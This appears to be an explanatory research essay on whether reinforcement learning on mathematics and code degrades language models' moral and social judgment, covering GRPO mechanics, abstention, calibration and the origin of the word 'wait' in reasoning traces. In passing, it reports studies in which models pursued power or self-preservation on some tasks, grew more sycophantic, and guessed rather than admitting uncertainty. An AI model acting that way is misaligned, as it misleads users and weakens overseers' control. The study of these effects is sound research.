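# Why reasoning training on mathematics and code may transfer poorly to moral and social judgment

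## The hypothesis and how it could be tested

Large language models learn to reason at length largely by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. Most of these problems come from mathematics and code. For example, a competition question might ask how many ways eight people can sit around a table if two of them refuse to sit next to each other. The answer is 3,600, counting rotations as the same seating, and a program can instantly mark any reply right or wrong.

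A friend who has found out that a colleague pads her expense claims by about twenty pounds a month might ask whether to report it. A good reply depends on how sure the friend is, what the employer would do to the colleague, and whether the friend wants a verdict or someone to think it through with. Sensible people would answer differently, and no program can mark the reply.

Some researchers suspect that practice on problems like the seating question teaches a model habits that work badly when the friend writes in. Testing this requires some knowledge of how developers train these models.

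### How a model learns to reason

Developers first train a network, called the base model, to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The base model can continue a document but has had no training in answering questions. Developers call all later training post-training, and they combine several methods in it.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while thinking, before its answer. In one method, fine-tuning on traces, developers collect these traces, often from a stronger model, and train the new model to imitate them. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. The common method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. A person need not do the marking. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for one large batch of pairs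 used to train Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, the developers had a large model write all the better answers and a very small one write all the worse ones.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of copying examples. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *SmolTulu* (2024), which credits the method to Lambert and colleagues, contrasts these yes-or-no rewards with the older practice of training a second model to score the answers. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

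A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long trace before it answers. Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the trace on or off.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, combined several of these methods to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in the order described in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The company first applied RLVR straight to a base model, an approach known as zero-RL. It used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of its group. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote longer traces as training went on and began to revisit its earlier steps, but its text was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on traces, some of them corrected output from R1-Zero, and ran RLVR again. The model this produced generated about 600,000 worked examples. DeepSeek added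 200,000 examples without reasoning and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning used program checks for mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models for general prompts. If R1 answers the friend's question badly, any of these steps could be responsible.

### A chain of four links

The hypothesis is a causal chain:

1. Outcome rewards favour certain habits of reasoning, because those habits produce more correct final answers in mathematics and code.
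2. The habits become general, so that the model also shows them on prompts unlike the ones it trained on.
3. The habits appear when the prompt is a moral or social question.
4. They make the model's judgment on such questions worse.

Evidence for one link does little to support the others. For example, a model might well list everyone the friend's decision affects and give better advice as a result. In that case, the habit would have transferred without doing harm.

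Case enumeration, one of three habits that matter here, means listing and checking every possibility, reading or consideration before answering. It suits the seating problem, which has a finite number of cases that the solver can settle one by one. The question of the padded expenses has no fixed set of considerations, and a long list can give a trivial worry as much room as a serious one.

The second habit is treating any question as if it had a single correct answer. A checker gives "it depends" a zero, the same score as a wrong number. But the friend may need to hear that the answer depends on the circumstances, and which circumstances matter.

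Escalating commitment means growing firmer in a conclusion as reasoning goes on, without new grounds for it. In mathematics a second check by a different route is a real reason for more confidence. A third pass over the same facts about the colleague adds no such reason, even if the wording of the trace gets surer each time. (Enumeration and commitment pull in opposite directions, since one keeps possibilities open and the other closes them. Both can still occur in one long trace.)

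It is hard to predict whether a habit that a model learns on a narrow task will spread to other tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can profit by betraying a partner. The opponent cooperated, and the model learned to betray. It then behaved more selfishly on separate tests such as the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split a sum of money. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned on mathematics answers that were written inside a box. The model afterwards boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other prompts. When the training examples also gave a reason for the box, the figure rose to 94.5%. A neutral filler sentence in place of the reason still produced 62.5%,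 and the researchers could not explain why. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is closer to the hypothesis because it used reinforcement learning, but it rewarded a behaviour that was already social, whereas a reward for correct sums has no social content to spread.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

No single work seems to state all four links. The chain is an assembly of claims that different researchers made about different tasks.

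The earliest clear statement of the part about single answers appears to be in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Ni and colleagues asked models to predict how human annotators would split over questions such as whether a post is hateful. Reasoning models did worse than ordinary chat models where people disagreed most, and Ni and colleagues suggested that optimising for deterministic answers may harm a model's grasp of debatable ones. Later that year, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar case about social situations in *Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning*. They argued that deduction towards a verifiable solution is poorly suited to social cues, which rarely point to a definite answer, and that it encourages "cognitive rumination", in which a model over-analyses simple cues in redundant loops and responds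 wrongly or late. Marjanović and colleagues had already used "rumination" for R1's tendency to re-examine versions of a problem it had already considered.

The closest source on growing certainty is *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a hypothesis that sparse, checkable rewards encourage a model to settle on an answer when the evidence is weak. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, blame weak verifiability for failures at theory of mind, the skill of working out what other people believe, want or feel. They argue that without the intermediate steps that a solver can check in mathematics, long reasoning amplifies noise and can overwrite a correct first intuition.

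The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* comes closest to a full statement of the hypothesis, though it is about philosophy. It lists three ways RLVR might damage open-ended thinking: fewer distinct ideas, less willingness to admit uncertainty, and worse prose whose vagueness is hard to notice. It also concedes that RLVR teaches models to hold a long argument together and check its steps, which are philosophical skills too.

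These papers mostly infer the cause from the kind of task developers used to train the models. That inference is reasonable, but two other possible causes would produce many of the same failures.

### Two rival explanations

The first rival explanation is limited capability. Moral and social questions are hard, and a model may lack the ability to track several people's interests and beliefs at once. The habits could be symptoms of this limit, since a model that cannot tell which consideration matters will list them all.

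The other rival explanation is a shortage of moral data or reward. The model could learn to answer the friend well, but its training contained too few good examples and did not reward good judgment. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some support for this. Models trained on open-ended prompts with a learned reward model improved at mathematics and code almost as much as under RLVR on mathematics. But gains on open-ended tasks required the reward model, and they levelled off when a program checked the answers, whichever prompts were used. A plateau looks more like the result of a missing reward than of a harmful habit, which should lower scores. However, the experiments ran in non-thinking mode, so they did not test whether long traces cause harm.

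The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| Change | Harmful habits | Limited capability | Scarce moral data or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same training | Little gain, or a loss if the habits grow stronger | Clear gain | Modest gain, since the shortage remains |
| Shorter reasoning | Better judgment | Worse judgment, or no change | Little change |
| Added moral training | Helps mainly if it changes how the model reasons | Small gains that fade on new cases | Large gains, even with long traces |
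| Mathematics-only training of a base model | Worse judgment, with the habits visible in the traces | No harm, and some gain if general ability grows | Little change |

Shortening a model's reasoning is a weak test of the hypothesis. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's accuracy on each mathematics problem peaks at a certain length of reasoning and then falls, and that its own long traces sometimes overwhelm it. A similar fall on moral questions may therefore reflect a general difficulty with long text. Adding moral training is also an ambiguous test, because good examples of moral reasoning supply both knowledge and a new style, and either could explain an improvement.

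That leaves mathematics-only training as the sharpest test. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to running it in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately in two ways on the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised its average on four benchmarks outside formal reasoning from 45.7 to 53.2, while fine-tuning on traces from a larger model's thinking mode lowered it from 45.7 to 21.1. This counts against any broad claim that rewarding correct mathematics makes a model worse at other work, and suggests that imitation may be the cause instead. But the four benchmarks cover conversational question answering, common sense about time, instruction following and the detection of made-up content, and none includes anything like the friend's question.

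### Three research designs

The easiest test is to ask one model the same questions with its thinking mode on and then off. Both modes use the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace. Gong and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models and got mixed results on theory of mind. The test cannot show where a bad trace came from. It can also miss harm from RLVR, which may have changed the model in ways that persist when thinking is off.

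A second design compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model built on the same base model. Ni and colleagues did this and, as a control, also asked the ordinary chat models to reason step by step, which improved those models' predictions of human disagreement. So something about the reasoning models other than writing out their reasoning made their predictions worse.

Comparing sibling models cannot settle what that something is, because siblings usually differ in several stages of training at once. Apart from R1 itself, the reasoning models in that study were smaller models fine-tuned on R1's output. Tu and colleagues found that either this kind of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could nearly eliminate "I don't know" responses. On a set of factual questions, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unattempted, while a sibling fine-tuned on R1's traces left 76 and one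 trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Even the label "non-reasoning" can mislead. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Instruct version of Olmo 3 went through the same fine-tuning on traces as the Think version, and then had RLVR of its own.

Only the third design examines training directly. Researchers compare checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in one training run. Trott argues in *How a model got its weights* that studying only the final checkpoint reveals little or nothing about how a model came to behave as it does. Few companies share earlier checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) made the design practical for outsiders by releasing checkpoints from every stage, along with models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

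Studies of other behaviours have shown why it helps to test checkpoints from each stage of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often an Olmo 3 model goes along with a user's mistaken or doubtful view. The rate more than doubled during preference tuning and then persisted through RLVR, so anyone who tested only the finished reasoning model could have attributed the increase to the wrong stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured how often an Olmo 3 model pursued means, such as power or self-preservation, that would serve almost any goal. The model did so on 19 of 76 tasks after fine-tuning, 29 after preference tuning, 35 at step 200 of RLVR and 9 at the end of RLVR. RLVR could therefore appear to increase the tendency if researchers tested the model at step 200, or to reduce it if they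 tested the model at the end.

The closest existing test that could be adapted to moral judgment is in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which tracked a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code alone. The model's success at recalling information from a crowded prompt fell from 59% to 51%. Nobody appears to have published similar measurements of moral judgment over the course of mathematics-only training.

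Checkpoints also have weaknesses. Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from an inherited one. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by running the stages in several orders. A researcher interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2025) pointed out that random variation between runs also affects how models generalise, and that outsiders rarely see more than one run of a large model. According to the essay on intermediate checkpoints, even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning may be indirectly influenced by it, if developers had fine-tuned the checkpoint on traces from an RLVR-trained model.

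### What "worse" can mean without an answer key

Every one of these designs needs a measure of judgment, and the friend's question has no key. Researchers use four substitutes.

The first is distance from human judgments. Ni and colleagues take the share of people who give an item a certain label, $p_d$, and the share that the model predicts, $\hat{p}_d$, and average the gap over all items:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |p_d - \hat{p}_d|$$

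If 40% of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 10%, that post contributes an error of 0.3. The measure catches a failure that ordinary accuracy misses, because a model can predict the majority view every time and still greatly underestimate how many people disagree. However, it measures how well the model predicts opinions, and majorities can be wrong about morals.

Inconsistency is easier to detect. If a model advises reporting "fraud" but overlooking "rounding up" when the facts are the same, at least one answer is wrong. But consistency guarantees little about whether the answers are right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) drew dilemmas from four classic books and used a logic solver to confirm that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver could not determine which duty should take priority. Models trained to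 argue such cases, using rewards they gave themselves, became decisive but also easily swayed.

Expert grading assesses the reasoning instead of the verdict, as in *MOREBENCH* (2025), where moral philosophers wrote the criteria. Other studies place a model's arguments on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which rises from fear of punishment to universal principles. In *EMNLP* (2025), which tested models in the role of teachers, seven reasoning models scored higher than seven others on four of five kinds of dilemma. Reasoning models also got the top scores in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), but its authors doubt that the scale measures reasoning at all. Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble the way preference tuning teaches models to talk, so a high score may reflect vocabulary.

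The last substitute is missed intentions, where the model answers the literal question but overlooks what the person wanted. For example, a friend who hoped to rehearse an awkward conversation is instead told whether something counts as fraud. Some theory-of-mind tests have an answer key because the story fixes what each character believes. For open-ended replies, researchers often have to ask people, or a model standing in for them, which of two responses is better. People agree only moderately on this. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, human agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

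## How rewarding correct answers shapes reasoning

The first link in the chain is which habits an outcome reward strengthens. A single GRPO training step shows a good deal about this, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### One step of GRPO

For the problem about eight people around a table, the model writes several separate attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, sampled 64 attempts per problem, but this example uses eight. A program compares each final answer with 3,600 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose three attempts match.

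GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse an attempt did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward, and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. The mean here is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$, about 0.484. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each wrong one gets about −0.77.

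Training then adjusts the model's weights so that tokens (words or parts of words) in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in the other attempts become less probable. Advantages further from zero produce larger changes. The algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

The advantages depend only on the share of attempts that succeed, $\rho$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct attempt gets $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$. In a group of eight attempts, a lone success gets +2.65, while each success gets +0.38 if only one attempt fails. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model much more than another success on an easy one. If all eight attempts succeed or all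 eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

### What the reward strengthens

Suppose one of the three correct attempts starts by listing seatings one at a time, gives up after six lines, finds a quicker method, gets 3,600 and checks the result twice. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in that attempt the same advantage of +1.29, including the tokens of the abandoned list. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) explains that training therefore strengthens or weakens useful derivations, repeated checks and dead ends together. *Every Step Counts* (2026), which studies models that write database queries, defines a useless step as one whose removal would leave the final answer unchanged. It shows that GRPO still raises the probability of such a step in any attempt that scores above its group's average.

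This is true of one attempt, but the effect on a habit depends on the total across all the attempts in which it appears. Three pushes of +1.29 cancel five of −0.77, so a habit that appears in all eight attempts gets roughly no net push. A habit that appears at random gets pushes that tend to cancel over thousands of problems. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a related qualification that the reward reinforces text written after the model has reached the right answer when continuing is correlated with success, but not necessarily otherwise.

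The hypothesis therefore requires habits that are correlated with correct answers in mathematics, not just useless steps. Case enumeration is a good candidate because it is often the right method there. The habit need not cause the correct answers. If careful attempts tend both to set the problem up properly and to list cases, rewarding correct answers reinforces both habits, even if only the set-up helped.

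Rewarding correct answers favors longer search in the same way. If a model's first derivation is right half the time, and a second derivation by another route corrects one error in five without spoiling any correct answers, checking raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. The reward ignores length, so the model loses no reward by making its trace twice as long. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) analyzes a simple model of reasoning in which each step advances, idles or stops, and a problem needs a certain number of successful advances. In that model, when the reward ignores length, no strategy with a finite average number of steps is optimal. Something other than correctness has to end the trace, such as the maximum length of text the language model can handle.

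Training does not necessarily find a particular strategy just because it is optimal, though. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), by Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, analyses a task with two chains of linked points, where a model starts at one point and has to name the end of its chain. The model could wander backwards and forwards any number of times, still almost always finish at the right end, and receive the same reward as for walking straight there. The paper proves that training nonetheless produces the straight walk, as long as enough of the training problems need only a few steps. Without those easy problems, the model learned essentially nothing. The proof covers only a very simplified one-layer network, but experiments with Qwen models on mathematics were consistent with this result. Rewarding only the final answer therefore does not make wandering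 inevitable, and the mix of easy and hard problems affects what the model learns.

GRPO's original formula averages over the tokens in each attempt, so it reinforces each token of a correct 200-token attempt five times as strongly as each token of a correct 1,000-token attempt. It also penalises each token of a wrong attempt less when the attempt is long. All else being equal, this favours short reasoning on problems the model gets right and long reasoning on problems it gets wrong.

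Developers can also assign credit to separate parts of an attempt. DeepSeek's researchers tried a second model that scored each reasoning step, and *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes several later methods, including one that finds the first wrong step in a failed attempt and penalises only what follows. A model trained with one of these methods could have different habits from one trained with plain GRPO, even if a program checked the answers for both.

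### Knowing when to stop

One argument for the hypothesis is that mathematics tells a search when to end and moral questions do not. Call it the stopping-signal argument. There are 5,040 ways to seat eight people around a table, and the two who refuse to sit together are neighbours in 1,440 of them, which leaves 3,600. A second route is to seat one of the two first. The other then has five acceptable seats, and the remaining six people can sit in 720 ways, so the total is again 3,600. Two independent routes agree, and the model has a good reason to stop. (The program that assigns the reward marks the answer only afterwards, so while the model is writing it has to rely on checks like this.)

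In the case of the friend whose colleague pads her expenses, a model might consider how sure the friend is, then the colleague's job, then the other employees who claim honestly. No calculation shows that the list is complete or that the verdict is right. A model that has learned to search until a check succeeds might keep adding considerations, which would be case enumeration. Or it might stop for a bad reason, such as having already written the same verdict three times, which would be escalating commitment. The argument is attractive because one missing signal would explain both habits, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

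Part of moral reasoning can also be checked, so the two subjects differ less than they seem to. Some checks are factual, such as whether the employer agreed to a flat allowance that explains the extra twenty pounds. Others test consistency. If the model would advise reporting a junior colleague but not a manager, it should be able to identify a relevant difference between them. A model can also check whether it has overlooked anyone, such as the assistant who approves the claims and could take the blame. When a check fails, the model has a specific problem to fix. Rubric rewards, which score a reply against a list of criteria, could train a model to use these checks.

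But a reply that advises the friend to report the colleague and a reply that advises a private conversation with her could both pass every check. The choice between them depends on how much weight loyalty should have against honesty towards an employer, and no further check settles that. So moral reasoning has checks that can rule replies out, but often none that identifies a single best reply. A well-trained model could stop once the replies pass these checks and explain the remaining choice to the friend. The problem would then be a failure to learn when to stop, which better training might fix.

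A more damaging objection to the stopping-signal argument is that mathematics may not teach models to stop very well. Models carry on after reaching the correct answer, and researchers need methods to cut off the surplus text, so a successful check does not reliably end the search. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* gives a reason to expect this surplus even where checking is easy. Overlong traces on moral questions might then have the same cause as those in mathematics. One test is to measure how often a model keeps writing after first reaching its final verdict, on mathematical and moral questions of similar difficulty. The stopping-signal argument predicts a clearly higher rate on the moral questions.

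### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Researchers have tested the reward's effect on uncertainty much more. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a harder problem. One guess is right, four are wrong, and the other three attempts end with "I don't know". The program gives the correct guess 1 and everything else 0, so the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. The five guesses receive a total of +1.13 and the three "I don't know" answers a total of −1.13, so training favours guessing even though four of the five guesses were wrong. On average, the same holds for any guess with some chance of being right, as long as wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn zero.

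A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $\lambda$, then a guess with probability $q$ of being right is worth $q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average. Answering pays only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, the threshold that *TIAR* (2026) derives for this reward. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%.

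GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. He and colleagues point out that when a group of answers contains only two different reward values, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. In a group with three correct answers and five wrong ones, each correct answer gets +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. Most groups in their training runs had only one or two reward values, so a model could hardly learn how much an error mattered. They dropped the division, rescaled the rewards to keep large penalties from destabilising training, and stated a required level of confidence in each prompt. As the required level rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their four-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose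 from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with ordinary RLVR hardly reacted to the stated level.

Penalizing errors can make training collapse, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). This could happen if a model always abstains, because every response in a group then gets the same reward and training gives the model no signal to start answering again. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race* that the balance between payoffs also matters for models that could bluff with a verdict no program could verify.

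### How much abstention falls

If this account is right, RLVR should make models less willing to decline questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four models before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and gave no reward for declining a solvable problem. On word problems missing essential information, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in all four models, on factual questions as well as mathematical ones, so the effect spread beyond the subject of training.

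Researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, which were not part of this training, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell somewhat, for example from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A much smaller model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mix.

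These results fit the idea that a missing reward caused the damage, since a modest change in the problems and the reward reversed most of it. They are weaker evidence that the model had learned to judge its own uncertainty, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable and a model that declined every one would have scored 100%.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the friend's situation. It combines 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, questions that depend on personal viewpoint and questions where the user's intention is unclear. It counts a reply as abstention not only if it says "I don't know" but also if it adds caveats, points out what is missing or answers only in part, which is much closer to what the friend needs.

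Tülu 3 is a series of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. In tests of these checkpoints, abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then worsened during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. Because the checkpoints come from the same training sequence, the decline is fairly direct evidence of RLVR's effect. It is also consistent with the reward's incentive to answer.

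Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from, but this is less direct evidence about rewarding correct answers, because developers made both by fine-tuning on reasoning traces. One of them, s1.1, was also tested with its thinking cut off at various lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens. More thinking made it more accurate on solvable problems, while its abstention on unsolvable ones stayed flat or fell. The traces often contained doubts but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

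This pattern is some evidence against the rival explanation that models lack the ability. Increasing the parameter count from 8 billion to 405 billion had almost no effect on abstention in the Llama models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, and the doubts in the traces suggest that the models often notice the problem. A suitable reward could teach them to act on those doubts. *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, gives 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing, but subtracts a point for declining a question that has an answer. A model trained this way on everyday requests might ask the friend how sure she is before offering a verdict.

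### Other side effects

Tu and colleagues use the term "RLVR tax" for several drawbacks, including models abstaining less often and worse calibration, meaning a larger gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On factual questions, the average gap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.598 for the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 0.684 for a related model trained with reinforcement learning, and 0.692 for one fine-tuned on R1's traces.

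The comparison between DeepSeek's chat model V3 and R1 showed the opposite. The calibration gap narrowed from 0.496 to 0.317, and accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, even though R1 left only 81 questions unattempted and V3 left 480. So a model can become better calibrated while attempting far more questions. R1 had several kinds of training, so neither the good results nor the bad ones can be attributed to RLVR alone.

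The evidence on following instructions is similarly mixed. Several studies that Tu and colleagues review found that reasoning models break more of a user's requirements, particularly in long replies. Another found that RLVR improved performance on 58 precise constraints, such as a required format, although models tended to overfit to the constraints they had practised. If the friend asks for help thinking and not for a verdict, it would be hard to write a program that checks whether the reply respects that request. Success with formats may therefore be weak evidence that a model will respect it.

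Tu and colleagues add that these drawbacks are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. Fine-tuning on long reasoning and training on human preferences can produce similar patterns. In the Qwen figures, for example, imitating R1's traces harmed calibration slightly more than reinforcement learning did.

### New ability or better selection

Many researchers think that RLVR mostly "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Others think it can add new abilities. Researchers usually test this by giving a model $k$ attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If a base model catches up with its RLVR-trained version when both get many attempts, training has probably improved how the model selects solutions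 more than it has expanded the range of solutions it can produce.

Tu and colleagues summarise evidence for and against the view that training gives models new reasoning abilities. When base models get as many attempts as their trained versions, the performance gap often shrinks or disappears, and training can reduce the variety of a model's answers. However, very long training runs have produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model was weak.

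Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained a small network to recognise images, with some classes much more common than others, and then applied GRPO with a reward for correct labels. Training on the common classes reduced the share of images that the network could label correctly within several attempts. Training on the rare classes increased it at first, until the network began to forget the common ones. Language models showed a related pattern. With a mixture of problems, RLVR mainly improved performance on the easy ones, while the hard problems did more to extend what a model could solve. On this view, training a model on mathematics it can already partly do should produce sharpening.

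A study of a model's internal activity during training supports the sharpening view in one narrow case. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on school arithmetic problems. Its success on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They planted mistakes in correct solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to detect them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for the main type of mistake scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. Other probes, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the token where the model gives its answer but close to chance at the reasoning steps before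 it.

RLVR therefore seems to have changed the answers this model gave much more than how it represented arithmetic mistakes. The model was small and improved only a little, so larger changes may occur elsewhere. The probes also could not have detected the habits in question here, because a model can become far more inclined to list cases without any change in how it represents mistakes.

If RLVR mainly sharpens habits the base model already has, the habits in the hypothesis could come from pretraining. A base model was trained on proofs that go through every case and on letters of advice that focus on the one thing that matters. Rewarding correct mathematical answers could make the first style more common in mathematics and leave the second intact in advice to the friend. The habits would do harm only if the change also affected prompts that look nothing like a proof, as the fall in refusals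 affected factual questions.

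## Which stage of training creates the habits

The habits could have come from pretraining or from a later stage before RLVR. Mid-training follows pretraining. The base model still learns to predict the next word, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text that sometimes includes reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on traces and preference tuning come after that. A developer who wants to remove a habit needs to know which of these stages to change.

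The word "wait" is easy to count automatically across many models, unlike case enumeration, and reasoning models often write it just before they go back over a step. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, "wait" and similar words became several times more common, which encouraged the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model to reconsider its steps. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, checked where the word comes from.

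### Following one word through training

Researchers counted "wait" in the output of 120 finished models, mainly on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. They also counted it in earlier checkpoints and base models where developers had released them. They treated the word as absent if it appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

Eighteen of the models were trained with zero-RL from base models that lacked the word. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it. RLVR can evidently make a model much better at mathematics without producing the best-known sign of reconsideration.

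Fine-tuning on traces, by contrast, added "wait" to the output of 13 of the 14 models whose bases lacked the word. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, rarely wrote "wait" but began many sentences with "but" and "perhaps", so it seems to have copied a different habit from its training traces.

| Model and training stage | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
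| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Olmo 3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B, zero-RL on mathematics | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, RLVR after fine-tuning and preference tuning | 90.0% → 91.0% | 3.86 → 4.52 |

The first two models in the table share a base, Qwen2.5-32B. Its starting accuracy differs because the two tests used different prompts. Both models reached about 90% accuracy, but only the one trained to imitate traces writes "wait".

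Olmo 3 learned the word during mid-training, when its developers added thinking traces to the training data. Zero-RL then raised the word's frequency from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. When RLVR came after fine-tuning and preference tuning, as it does in many released reasoning models, the frequency hardly changed.

Even the increase under zero-RL depends on how the training is done. Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo 3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting level, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times by the same point in the developers' run.

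They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to use the word, training it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait," and the model then wrote it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model did not write the word once in about three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when they repeated the experiment with a much higher length limit. This makes it less likely that GRPO removed the word only by favouring shorter text, which was possible in the first run because many of the fine-tuned model's answers hit the limit and earned no reward.

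### Does "wait" still signal a mistake?

A model may write "wait" more often because it detects more mistakes, or merely out of habit. Kou and colleagues used an injected-error test to distinguish these explanations. They took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy containing one arithmetic mistake. For the seating problem, the correct version might say that there are 5,040 ways to seat eight people around a table, and the altered copy 5,400. The model continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

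Let $H$ be the share of continuations with the word after a mistake, and $F$ the share after correct steps. The standard measure of how well a signal separates the two cases is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. If the word is equally common in both cases, $d'$ is zero.

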